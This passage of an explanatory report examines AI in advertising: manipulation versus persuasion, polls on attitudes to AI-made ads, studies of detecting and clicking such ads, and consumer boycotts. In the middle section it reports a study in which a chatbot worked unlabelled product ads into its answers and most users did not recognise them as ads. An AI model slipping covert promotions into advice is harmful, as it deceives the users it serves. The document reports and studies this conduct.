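Age alone is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. Americans aged 60 and over filed 14% of the FBI complaints that mentioned AI but accounted for 39% of the losses. Their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for the rest. Older people may be easier to deceive, or they may have more savings to lose. But among people who told the FTC that they had lost money to fraud, 40% of those aged 18 to 29 said it began on social media, compared with 14% of those aged 80 and over.

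### Telling manipulation from persuasion

A fake investment ad is wrong because it is false, but a betting company's offer can be manipulative even if it is completely true. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Their definition suggests asking whether an ad would still work if viewers knew why they were seeing it and what it relied on to persuade them.

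An ad can also manipulate people without secrecy. A man with a gambling problem may know exactly why he is seeing a betting ad and still place the bet. A working test should therefore count an ad as persuasion rather than manipulation only if it meets two conditions: it would still work on a viewer who understood how it worked, and that viewer would accept its influence when thinking calmly.

Suppose the betting company offers a genuine free bet of $10. A football fan who bets a few dollars at weekends sees the offer on Saturday afternoon. He wouldn't mind learning that he was shown it because he follows a team, and on Monday he has no objection to having taken it, so the ad has persuaded him. The man who is trying to stop betting sees the same offer at 1 a.m., because that is when he usually clicks. The ad may meet the first condition, since he might still bet if this were explained to him.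 It fails the second, because he had already decided, when calm, not to bet. The ad therefore manipulates him even though the offer is true, and a reviewer who saw only the text could not distinguish his case from the fan's.

The second condition can be too broad. A bakery's ad also tempts people who meant to eat less, and few would call that manipulation. It makes sense to treat manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on how much a person stands to lose and how hard the impulse is to resist. One could also object that a delivery algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions, but the man loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone intended it. Intent still matters for blame and perhaps for the law.

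Researchers could test both conditions with an experiment. They would first ask all viewers which kinds of ads they want to avoid. Asking only afterwards would be less reliable, because someone who loses a bet may regret it even if he was happy to place it. They would then tell a random half of the viewers why an ad had reached them, and compare how many in each half bought the product.

### Persuasion knowledge

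People can judge a sales attempt only if they recognise it as one. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over their lives about how others try to influence them. Suppose a friend praises a jacket, and the listener then learns that the friend earns a commission on it. The listener now recognises the praise as a sales pitch and may discount it, argue back or look elsewhere.

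Recognising an ad doesn't always make people resist it. In Sahni and Nair's experiment, labelling restaurant listings as ads brought in more calls. Persuasion knowledge lets people decide how to respond, and they can respond favourably.

Most online ads have familiar cues that mark them as ads, such as a frame or a position at the edge of the page. Native ads have fewer of these cues because they match the form of the content around them. A chatbot can make an ad blend in even more by placing it in the middle of advice the user asked for.

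### Who notices an ad in a chatbot's answer?

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked ads into the text of its answers and tested it on 179 people in the United States. The participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then for whatever they liked. One group saw no ads, another saw the ads without a label, and a third saw them with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

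The system imitated the targeting that platforms already use. A language model inferred each person's interests, demographics and personality from the chat, and the software assigned a product that matched the topic. If the product was relevant, the chatbot worked it into its answer. The average conversation contained nearly eight ads.

In each group that got ads, between two-thirds and seven-eighths of people noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions." The label helped little. About half of the 58 people in the labelled group said they hadn't noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it.

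The ads also affected how people used and rated the chatbot. Of the 119 people who got ads, 27 asked it about the advertised products. The group that used the stronger model, GPT-4o, with unlabelled ads rated the chatbot more credible and helpful than any other group did, including those without ads. People may see advice as more useful when it names a specific product. However, when GPT-4o judged answers in a separate test, it gave those from the advertising system lower scores in every category.

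When the ads were labelled, participants trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. When researchers asked about such ads openly, many people called them manipulative or intrusive. This counts against unlabelled chatbot ads under the test's first condition, because part of their appeal depended on people not knowing about them.

The study didn't measure what people bought, and only seven participants clicked on any link in the answers. Each combination of model and ad format had only about 30 participants, so the differences in ratings are imprecise. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity. A commercial service with fewer ads would probably annoy people less, but Tang and colleagues point out that its users might find the ads even harder to spot.

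Part of the problem was that the label applied to the whole answer, so readers had to open it to find out which product an advertiser was promoting. Several participants instead asked the chatbot why it had recommended something, or told it to stop. Tang and colleagues suggest building ad controls into the conversation. That would suit how people use chatbots, provided the chatbot answers truthfully and follows instructions.

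Even a label that everyone notices may change people's opinion of the persuader more than their response to it. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, participants learned halfway through that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had access to these signals than when it didn't. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.33 points. Yet participants showed no sign of moving less towards the chatbot's view after they knew. The experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a difference, and because everyone learned at the same point, fatigue or familiarity may also explain the lower ratings.

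Knowing that AI made an ad can have a similarly limited effect. Meguellati and colleagues found that people's preference for AI-made ads was 21.2 percentage points lower when they correctly identified them as AI-made, but 29.4% of participants chose an AI ad even though they knew AI had made it. Those participants also knew they were looking at ads, while chatbot users may not know when they are seeing one.

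### How companies combine ads and chatbots

OpenAI and Google differ in how closely they integrate ads with AI answers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers, for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that the ads would match the current conversation, but that advertisers would not see people's chats or influence the answers. In 2024 Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. In May 2025 it said it was testing ads below and within the answers in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

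OpenAI's announced ad format should be easier to recognise than the ads Tang and colleagues tested, so their results may not apply to it. Ads within an answer are closer to those they tested, although a separate, labelled box would still be easier to spot than a sentence in the chatbot's own voice.

In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on its other apps. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. That person will recognise the ad but may not connect it with the chat, and an ordinary "Sponsored" label wouldn't reveal the connection.

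Meta said it would not use chats about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads, but its list of examples did not mention money troubles. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pay the rent after losing money at a casino reveals more than a few late-night clicks would. Unless Meta excludes such conversations, a system that optimises for sales could learn to show people loan offers at these moments.

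## What do people think of AI-made ads, and do they act on it?

If buyers rejected AI-made ads, firms would lose money by running them, and deceptive ones would be less of a problem. Polls in 2026 suggest that many people would like to reject AI-made ads. But people often tell pollsters one thing and shop differently, and they can't reject an ad for being AI-made unless they can tell that it is.

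### What people told pollsters

Gallup and Bentley University interviewed 3,270 American adults between May 4 and 11, 2026. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 79% said they had seen ads in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. The main question, printed in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), was neutrally worded: "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" Of the responses, 49% were negative, 19% positive and 32% neither. Adults under 30 were the most critical (66% negative), and those aged 45 to 59 were the least (38%).

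Other polls used different questions. Gartner's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026) is about which brands people would rather buy from. Harris, Lab42 and CivicScience each asked whether AI ads would change what people buy. Marketing Brew (2026) reported the Harris poll from an advertising festival in Cannes, Pirc (2026) describes the Lab42 poll in *Why AI-Created Advertising Can Hurt Purchase Likelihood*, and EMARKETER's *Many US adults avoid, distrust brands that use AI ads* covers the CivicScience poll. Nanji's *AI Ads* reports on a poll of young consumers by the IAB, a trade body for online advertising. PPC Land covers a poll of television viewers for FreeWheel, an advertising technology company owned by Comcast.

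| Poll | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | Gallup and Bentley University | 49% negative about businesses using AI to create ads, 19% positive |
| Gartner | 1,539 US consumers, October 2025 | Gartner, which advises marketing executives | 50% would prefer brands that keep generative AI out of their messages, ads and content |
| Harris | Consumers worldwide, published June 2026 | The 4As, an ad agencies' association, and Infillion, an ad technology firm | 63% less likely to buy from a brand that uses AI-generated ads |
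| Lab42 | 500 consumers, 2026 | Lab42, a market research firm | 41% less likely to buy, 15% more likely, 44% no difference |
| CivicScience | US adults | CivicScience, a polling firm | About a third less likely to buy, 12% more likely |
| IAB | 505 Americans aged 16 to 43, October 2025 to January 2026 | The IAB and Sonata Insights | 45% positive about AI-generated ads |
| FreeWheel | 2,496 US adults, April 2026 | Comcast | About 10% disliked the AI ads they saw |

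People in the industry misjudge these attitudes in both directions. The IAB also polled 104 advertising executives, and 82% believed that young consumers felt positive about AI ads, but the share of young consumers who did was 37 points lower. Yet in FreeWheel's *AI in TV Advertising* (2026), 48% of television ad buyers and 39% of sellers assumed that viewers found AI-made ads off-putting.

### Why the answers vary so much

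Harris, Lab42 and CivicScience asked almost the same question, but the share of people who said they would buy less ranges from about a third to 63%. Lab42 let people answer that AI would make no difference, and 44% did. Harris seems to have asked people whether they agreed with statements, a format that inflates agreement because some people agree with nearly anything. One statement was that they would love it if brands never mentioned "meaningless AI marketing" again, which few people would disagree with because the wording already calls the marketing meaningless.

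In the polls that allowed a neutral answer, critics outnumber fans by similar ratios, 2.6 to one in the Gallup poll and about 2.7 to one in the Lab42 and CivicScience polls.

None of these questions measured how much less likely people would be to buy. If 41% of the jacket firm's customers became 5% less likely to buy and 15% became 5% more likely, that would match Lab42's results, and the firm's sales would fall by 1.3%.

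Sponsors can influence the results by choosing the questions and who answers them. FreeWheel asked viewers about ads they had seen, while Gallup asked about a business practice. Someone can enjoy a commercial but still wish a person had made it. The IAB polled young people "who engaged with ads", according to IAB Hong Kong (2026). In its youngest group, aged 16 to 27, 39% felt negative about AI ads. Some months later, 66% of Gallup's 18-to-29-year-olds felt negative.

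But sponsors in the advertising business don't always publish good news about AI. The 4As, which represents agencies that sell human creative work, presented the Harris results under the title *I Never Asked for This*. Canva, which sells AI design tools, published equally harsh figures from another Harris poll, of 3,547 consumers in seven countries. According to TechIntelPro's *Canva Study* (2026), 70% said AI-generated ads were "missing their soul". They were probably agreeing with the pollster's wording, since so many people are unlikely to have come up with the same phrase.

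Whether a majority approves of AI in advertising can depend on the wording of the question. In the Gallup poll, 75% found it acceptable for businesses to use AI to help employees brainstorm or draft ads. The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* reports that in a March 2026 poll of 4,047 Americans by the research firm Humantel, only 25% were comfortable with AI helping to create the ads they see. It is easier to call something acceptable than to feel comfortable with it, and Gallup's question also specified early drafts and clear disclosure.

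Results by age also differ between surveys. Gallup found young adults the most hostile, but CivicScience found them the most open: 18% of those under 30 said they were more likely to buy from a brand that uses AI in its ads, compared with 1% of those over 65.

### What people object to

Gallup's respondents objected most to AI imitating people. While 53% accepted AI-made text, images or video in the finished ad, 62% rejected AI-made people or voices, even if the business disclosed them.

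Eeriness may be one reason some AI ads fail. *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (University of Mississippi, 2026) describes research by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, who point to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost human but not quite. They add that an AI-made picture of a hungry child, for example, can leave viewers feeling tricked, because they are expected to respond emotionally to a machine-made scene that never happened.

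Even an AI-made ad without strange faces can look like a shortcut. When Lab42 asked what people associated with brands' use of AI, the most common criticisms were that it was lazy (25%), less personal (24%), less authentic (23%) and less trustworthy (21%). Choi and Magee argue that viewers accept AI more readily when a campaign couldn't work without it. People enjoyed Coca-Cola's 2023 campaign, which let fans use AI to make their own pictures with its logo, but they mocked its 2025 Christmas commercial, which human animators could have made. By this argument, personalising ads might make AI more acceptable, because no firm could film a separate ad for every viewer.

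Fear of deception goes beyond advertising. In *Growing on Us* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults by the advertising group Dentsu, the most common reasons for skepticism about the future of AI were difficulty telling fake from real (44%), difficulty telling human work from AI's (42%) and job losses (41%). Fewer (34%) cited privacy. In the Lab42 poll, 29% said a brand's use of AI made them question whether its information was accurate.

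Worry about jobs may help explain why young people were so critical in the Gallup poll. Marco Marabelli of Bentley University says that students and young professionals fear for their own prospects, and that young people also worry about the electricity and water that data centers use. More convincing or truthful pictures wouldn't answer these objections, because they concern workers and the environment. Consumers who share them have a reason to avoid AI-made ads even when the ads do buyers no harm.

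The use of personal data bothers people more than AI authorship does, at least when pollsters ask about disclosure. In a study published in January 2026, the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, polled 1,245 American consumers. Most wanted companies to disclose how they use data (72%), what data they collect (71%) and whom they share it with (69%). Fewer wanted to know whether AI makes automated decisions (60%) or whether companies use it in advertising (51%). Tracy Adams, a research director at the foundation, argues from this that a label saying only "AI was used" would miss the real source of distrust. That conclusion also suits advertisers, who would have to apply the labels, and about half of those polled still wanted to know whether companies use AI in advertising.

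### Polls on tailoring

Nearly all these polls are about who or what made an ad. The few about tailoring ads to the viewer get more favourable answers. FreeWheel found 76% of viewers open to companies using AI to create personalised ads. Hub, a research firm, asked 3,000 television viewers about both. TV Technology's *Study: Younger Viewers More Distracted But More Receptive to Ads* reports that viewers liked the idea of AI making ads more relevant, but over a third felt negative about AI-generated commercials.

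"Personalised" and "relevant" describe what the viewer gets but leave out the data the company needs to provide it, and people respond differently when they notice the data collection. *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises research by the marketing professor Wayne Hoyer, who finds that people are less likely to buy when personalised ads feel too intrusive. The head of Outward Intelligence writes in Fortune (2026) that 41% of American adults in its poll called AI ads intrusive and another 33% said it depended on how personalised the targeting was. His article is mainly about ads inside AI chatbots, so "AI ads" may not mean ads made by AI.

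The polls therefore provide good evidence that people dislike AI authorship, but very little evidence of how people would feel about AI-made micro-targeted ads if someone explained how the ads worked.

### Can people recognise an AI-made ad?

People may be worse at spotting AI-generated ads than they think. In Canva's poll, 65% said such ads were "so obvious it's laughable". But James Dunn, who published a study of AI-generated faces in February, found that people were generally confident they could spot the faces, while those with average skill at recognising faces did only slightly better than chance, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*.

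The best evidence on ads comes from Exner and colleagues' study of Taboola's ads. Five people rated each of 460 AI-made and 1,291 human-made ad images on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". On average, the raters judged 59% of the AI images to be human-made or were unsure about them. They also suspected 25% of the human-made images of being AI-made.

Because human-made images were more common, people had made most of the images that raters thought were AI-made, roughly 320 of about 510. A shopper who avoided every ad that looked AI-made would mostly have avoided human work. The share of human work would be lower if more AI images were in circulation, but the same problem affects Gallup's 79%, which counts ads that looked AI-made to respondents.

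The raters relied on some accurate clues and some misleading ones. They took vivid, warm colors as a sign of AI, and AI images did tend to have them. But they also took large faces and attractive pictures as signs of human work, although the AI images scored higher for attractiveness and, among images with faces, tended to have larger ones.

Taboola's tool used an image model from 2022. When the researchers remade 48 of the images with models from 2024, the new versions looked less artificial on average, though some still looked clearly AI-made. Image models have improved since then, so people probably recognise a smaller share of AI-made ads today.

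### What people did when they saw the ads

Exner and colleagues compared AI-made with human-made ad images in matched sets with about 370 million impressions. In those sets, click-through rates depended on both whether AI or a person made the image and how it looked. The figure often cited for the study, more than 16 billion impressions, is for the whole dataset of about 305,000 ads.

| | Did not look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
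|---|---|---|
| AI-made image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are raw averages. The researchers then compared images within each matched set and adjusted for features such as color, contrast and attractiveness. An AI image that raters thought was definitely human-made had about 33% higher odds of a click than a human-made image that looked equally human. The advantage shrank as images looked more artificial, and disappeared once raters leaned slightly toward thinking an image was AI-made.

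Viewers may have clicked less on some ads because they suspected the images were AI-made. However, they saw no label, and the people who rated the images were not the people who saw the ads. Some images may have been garish, which would put viewers off regardless of how the images were made. The lower click rate for human-made images that looked AI-made fits this explanation, but it would also fit viewers wrongly suspecting AI. Adjusting for visual features reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the artificial look was not randomly assigned.

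Either way, the effect is modest compared with what people tell pollsters. AI-made images that looked AI-made had a click rate of 0.62%, about 5% less than the 0.65% average for all human-made images. Among ads meant to sell something, the researchers found no sign that looking AI-made changed the share of clickers who bought, though that estimate is imprecise. The ads ran in the summer of 2023, before Americans' recent cooling toward AI.

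Studies of labels should come closer to showing what people do when they know AI made an ad, but their results conflict. In the shampoo experiment by Lee, Ghose and colleagues, labelled AI ads got 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones. The research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video ads with 900 Americans, and EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports no significant decline in how much people liked the ad, remembered it or chose the brand. All four labels did make people more aware that AI had made the ad, according to TV Technology.

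The MediaScience test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the firm split the 900 people evenly between the four labels and an unlabelled version, each group had 180. With groups of that size, the test could reliably detect a fall from 50% to 35% in the share choosing a brand, but not a fall from 50% to 45%. The type of ad may matter too, because people decide in a moment whether to click on a banner, while a well-made video has more time to persuade them.

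Some people also say they have acted on their dislike. In The Harris Poll, 4As and Infillion's *I Never Asked for This* (2026), one in three consumers say they have disengaged from a brand that seemed too focused on AI. Disengaging could mean anything from unfollowing an account to switching to a rival, and nobody checked their answers against purchase records.

There are reasons to be cautious about such answers. Older people in the survey by El Fraihi and colleagues favored a tone that lowered engagement among people their age on Meta's platforms. Dislike of ads in general is also far more widespread than any change in behavior the experiments have found. In a Gartner poll, 81% of Americans said they aim to ignore ads of every kind, yet Facebook users to whom Meta had shown no ads for years valued the service about as much as users who saw ads.

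### What dislike can do in a market

Viewers' dislike of AI-made ads matters to a firm only if it costs more in lost sales than AI saves in production. Suppose the jacket firm replaces a $500 human-made ad with a $1 AI-made one, and 40% of viewers would recognise that AI made it. With the earlier margin of $20 and purchase rate of 0.5%, the firm can expect 50 sales from 10,000 viewers, 20 of them to people who would recognise the AI. Even if all 20 refused to buy, the firm would lose $400 in margin and save $499 in production.

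For a campaign that reaches a million people, the same viewers account for 2,000 sales, so a fall of only 1.25% in those sales would wipe out the saving. Public dislike therefore gives a national brand a reason to be careful with AI, but gives a small shop almost none. A big brand's ads also attract more attention from journalists and commenters, who can tell people that an ad was made by AI when they would not have noticed themselves.

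Whether dislike of AI discourages tailoring depends on what the firm would show instead. If it already has a human-made general ad, an AI-made version for cyclists has to sell more than that ad does. Suppose tailoring raises purchases by 5% among the 60% of viewers who don't notice the AI. A 7.5% fall among the other 40% would cancel the gain, so even mild dislike could make tailoring unprofitable. But if the general ad is also AI-made, people who dislike AI will dislike both versions, and the tailored one will keep its advantage. As more firms use AI for all their ads, dislike of AI will discourage tailoring less.

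Dislike of AI-made ads may also change how they look without making them rarer. If viewers click less on pictures that look artificial, the delivery algorithm will show those pictures less often and AI-made ads that pass for human work more often. Consumers would then recognise fewer ads as AI-made, even while the true number rises. A label could counteract this if people noticed it. The dislike may also fade, since Magee expects people to get used to AI in ads as they did to computer-generated effects in films.

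People who object to profiling have even fewer clues. A distorted hand can reveal that a picture is AI-made, but a jacket ad with a cyclist in the rain looks the same whether the platform chose the viewer from years of personal data or showed the ad to everyone reading an article about bicycles.

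## Can a boycott change what advertisers do?

A firm loses few sales when shoppers who dislike its AI-made ads act separately, but they can also organize a boycott, in which many customers stop buying from the firm until it changes something. A boycott has a chance of working if customers can see the offence, know which company committed it and can easily buy something else. Enough of them must also join, even though each person's purchases make little difference to the firm.

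### How large a boycott would have to be

Take an invented snack brand with sales of $100 million a year and a margin of 30%. It earns $30 million before costs such as advertising, and AI saves it $2 million a year on making ads. The damage from a boycott is

margin lost = yearly sales × margin × share of sales lost × fraction of the year

A boycott would have to cut the brand's annual sales by $6.7 million, or 6.7%, to cancel the saving. A 5% drop in sales lasting four weeks would cost the brand about $115,000 in margin, roughly 6% of the saving. A 5% drop lasting all year would cost $1.5 million, still less than the saving. If AI-tailored ads also raise sales by 2%, the brand gains another $600,000 in margin, and the boycott would have to cut sales by 8.7% to cancel both gains.

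A customer who spends $50 a year on these snacks brings in $15 of margin. About 133,000 such customers, out of two million, would have to leave completely before the brand lost money by using AI. Each of them knows that her own choice won't decide whether the ads continue. If the next-best snack costs her $5 more a year, she pays that alone, while everyone who dislikes the ads shares the benefit. Some people boycott anyway, because they don't want to fund something they think is wrong or because their friends are doing it, and a close substitute makes boycotting cheaper for them.

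The firm also has to believe that customers will come back if it gives in, so a boycott is more likely to work when outsiders can check whether its demands have been met. Anyone can see whether a Christmas commercial has real actors in it, but a customer who demands that a brand stop profiling her can't easily tell whether it has.

### Damage to reputation

Boycotts can also work by embarrassing a company. If bad publicity kept the snack brand's sales 0.5% lower, the brand would lose $150,000 in margin each year, more than its one-time loss from the four-week boycott. Investors, job applicants and retailers may react too, even if most shoppers don't.

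The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that media attention predicted concessions better than the number of people who signed up. Companies were also more likely to concede when their reputation or sales were already declining. Roughly a quarter of the boycotts that reached the national press won some concession, a respectable rate for a tactic that seldom reduces sales. That figure excludes boycotts that national newspapers didn't cover.

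### What happened to sales in measured boycotts

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin food company, praised President Trump. Prominent Latino figures called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) found, using purchase records from 33,486 households, that Goya's sales rose by 22% and that the gain disappeared within three weeks. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023), over 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott, so anyone judging by the coverage would have expected sales to fall.

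Only 7% of American households bought Goya products regularly, so more people could start buying them than could boycott them. Some regular customers also had trouble finding a replacement. Liaukonyte told MPR News, in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), that the boycott hurt Goya's beans, which have many substitutes, more than its adobo seasoning.

Studies that cover many companies also find small average effects. Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, after news reports of poor environmental, social or governance conduct. Firms often lost less than one store visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026). Most of these reports probably weren't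 accompanied by an organised boycott, so the study is better evidence about bad publicity than about boycotts.

A small average effect can hide strong reactions that cancel out. In BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026), Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell examined 116 occasions when companies took a public position on a divisive issue such as abortion law, using data from a card network that covers about a fifth of American consumer spending. When a quarter of consumers had heard of a company's stance, its revenue rose by about 3% in the following month. Political donors on the company's side spent about 19% more with it, and donors on the other side spent about 12% less. Both effects faded but were still detectable a year later.

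A boycott over AI-made ads would face less of a buycott, because few people will buy snacks to show support for image generators. But people probably feel less strongly about how a firm makes its ads than about abortion. Suppose, generously, that customers who account for half of the snack brand's sales object to AI and spend 12% less on the brand all year. The brand would lose 6% of its sales, just short of the 6.7% that would cancel its saving.

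### Why Bud Light was different

In April 2023, conservatives called for a boycott of Bud Light after the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales were down by 28% in the first three months and by 32% in the last quarter of the year. At the time of the boycott call, Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School told ABC News that "the vast majority of boycott calls fail," and other experts expected this one to fade.

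Aljoscha Janssen of Singapore Management University studied 585 households that had bought Bud Light regularly. These households cut their Bud Light purchases by 34% to 37%, or about thirteen cans a month, and replaced roughly half of that with other beer, according to the blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026). Even in this boycott, regular buyers kept buying nearly two-thirds as much Bud Light as before.

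The table applies these results to the snack brand.

| Pattern | Change in sales | Duration | Effect on the snack brand's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented boycott | −5% | Four weeks | −$115,000 |
| Average publicised stance | +3% | One month | +$75,000 |
| Goya | +22% | Two weeks | +$254,000 |
| Bud Light, first three months | −28% | Three months | −$2.1 million |

Of these patterns, only Bud Light's would cancel the $2 million saving, and it would take the full three months.

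Liaukonyte and colleagues give several reasons why this boycott lasted. Coors Light and Miller Lite taste much like Bud Light and are sold on the same shelf. Bud Light's customers were politically mixed, so nearly any stance would have upset many of them. People often drink beer in company, where friends can see the label. The company's response also kept the story in the news.

Stores then gave some of Bud Light's shelf space to other brands, so even shoppers who had never heard of the boycott were less likely to buy it. This loss of distribution outlasted the protest. Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate that the brand will sell 12.7 million barrels in the United States in 2026, 19.6% fewer than in 2024. The boycott can't explain all of that decline, and some of the lost business went to Michelob Ultra, which has the same owner and overtook Bud Light in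 volume in 2025.

AI-made ads could in principle provoke a boycott like the one against Bud Light if the brand has close substitutes. However, the Bud Light boycott grew out of a political conflict in which many people had already taken sides, and its supporters could point to a single post. So far, AI in advertising has no comparable group of organised, committed opponents.

### A boycott of an AI company

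The largest recent boycott in the AI industry concerned a military contract. A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to leave ChatGPT since January 2026 and grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI accepted work for the Pentagon. Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% and downloads fell by 13% in a day, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Anthropic's rival chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

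These figures make the boycott sound larger than it was. A 295% rise means that nearly four times as many people as usual removed the app, but very few do on an ordinary day. QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, while ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. The participant count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

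Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimates the cost of a much larger exodus. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth about $10 million a month. The annual loss would be $120 million, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion OpenAI was aiming for in 2026 (Alberto's own figure is 0.33%). He calls this a rounding error, but it is much larger relative to the disputed Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. A boycott has to outweigh the benefit of the disputed decision, which may be a tiny part of the company's business.

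OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, but he kept the contract. This fits King's finding that publicity matters more than lost sales, although critics outside the boycott were also pressing OpenAI.

The boycott's lasting effect is hard to measure because ChatGPT was already losing market share. By Alberto's figures, its share of the American chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before February. Users can also switch easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that only 17.6% used a single service.

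### When advertisers boycott a platform

Consumers can also press brands to withdraw their ads from a platform. In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers publicly paused their spending on Facebook as part of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign against hate speech. Facebook's revenue in that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier.

One reason is the way platforms sell ads. In the earlier auction, the jacket firm bids $1.00 for a click and the watch seller bids $0.90. If a third firm bids $0.85, the jacket firm still wins and pays $0.90. If the jacket firm joins a boycott, the watch seller wins and pays $0.85. The platform loses 5 cents, while the jacket firm gives up the 10 cents it would have kept. A boycott has to remove most of the bidders for the same viewers to hurt the platform seriously, and Facebook had millions of small advertisers who had not joined. The pandemic was also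 moving shops online, which increased demand for ads.

The campaign did get attention, and Facebook agreed to an outside audit of its controls over what appears next to ads. That concession addressed advertisers' worry about their own brands. Advertisers have less reason to fight micro-targeting, which they pay for because they think it sells their products. But they may well object to AI tools that embarrass them, as Meta's tools embarrassed REI.

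### Coca-Cola's Christmas ads

For Christmas 2024, Coca-Cola used generative AI to remake its 1995 commercial "Holidays Are Coming". Many viewers and artists mocked it, but the company released an updated AI version a year later. Islam ElDessouky, who oversees its creative strategy, told Food Dive that this was "one of our top-tested ads in history", that most people don't look at the technology behind a story, and that the company would keep going. Some evidence supported his confidence. Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* reports that in tests by the research firm System1, viewers who didn't know AI had been used rated the commercials 5.9 out of 6. A monitoring firm cited by Marketing-Interactive classed 93.8% of online discussion about the 2025 campaign as neutral.

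Coca-Cola's American holiday campaign for 2026 has a new commercial, "Enjoy Joy", that shows families and friends celebrating. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a turn away from AI after a backlash, and *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) calls it a return to live action. According to the Spanish trade site Reason Why, the company did without AI because the public's reception had been lukewarm (*Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad*, 2026).

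Coca-Cola itself has given no such reason. Its 2026 press release, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola*, never mentions AI, whereas the 2025 release, *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling*, had it in the title. The two campaigns also differ less than the headlines suggest, because the 2025 campaign already included a more traditional commercial, "A Holiday Memory", alongside the AI one. A different agency, Ogilvy, led the work in 2026, and a new agency often brings a new style.

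It isn't clear that the AI commercials have disappeared everywhere. medianet's *Coca-Cola startet Weihnachtskampagne 2026 mit Truck-Tour und Gewinnspiel* (2026) reports that Coca-Cola is showing last year's commercial again in Austria, but doesn't name the commercial. Marketing Dive reported in 2025 that "A Holiday Memory" was meant for the Americas and the Asia South-Pacific region, so the Austrian commercial could be the AI one or another film from the same campaign.

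Criticism probably contributed to the change in the United States, since the company dropped a format it had praised a year earlier. Nobody has published evidence that the company lost sales. If criticism was the cause, it worked through the company's reputation, and the commercial it changed carries much of the brand's image.

Coca-Cola also kept tailoring its ads to different groups. "Enjoy Joy" has one version for the general market and another for Hispanic audiences, and it runs on streaming and social media as well as television. Consumers who objected to AI images got what they wanted from this campaign, but those who objected to companies choosing ads by group did not.

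### Withdrawals and "no AI" pledges

McDonald's in the Netherlands gave in much faster. In December 2025 it removed an AI-made Christmas commercial within days of releasing it. Viewers had complained about the strange-looking people and the cynical message that Christmas is so terrible that one should hide in a McDonald's until January. A human-made version might have annoyed them too. The withdrawal came too soon for a boycott to have affected sales.

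Other brands have made promises in advance. Huxiu's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, describes several:

| Brand | Promise |
|---|---|
| Aerie, a clothing brand | No AI and no retouching in its pictures of people |
| Dove, owned by Unilever | No AI-made faces, and no use of AI to alter images of women |
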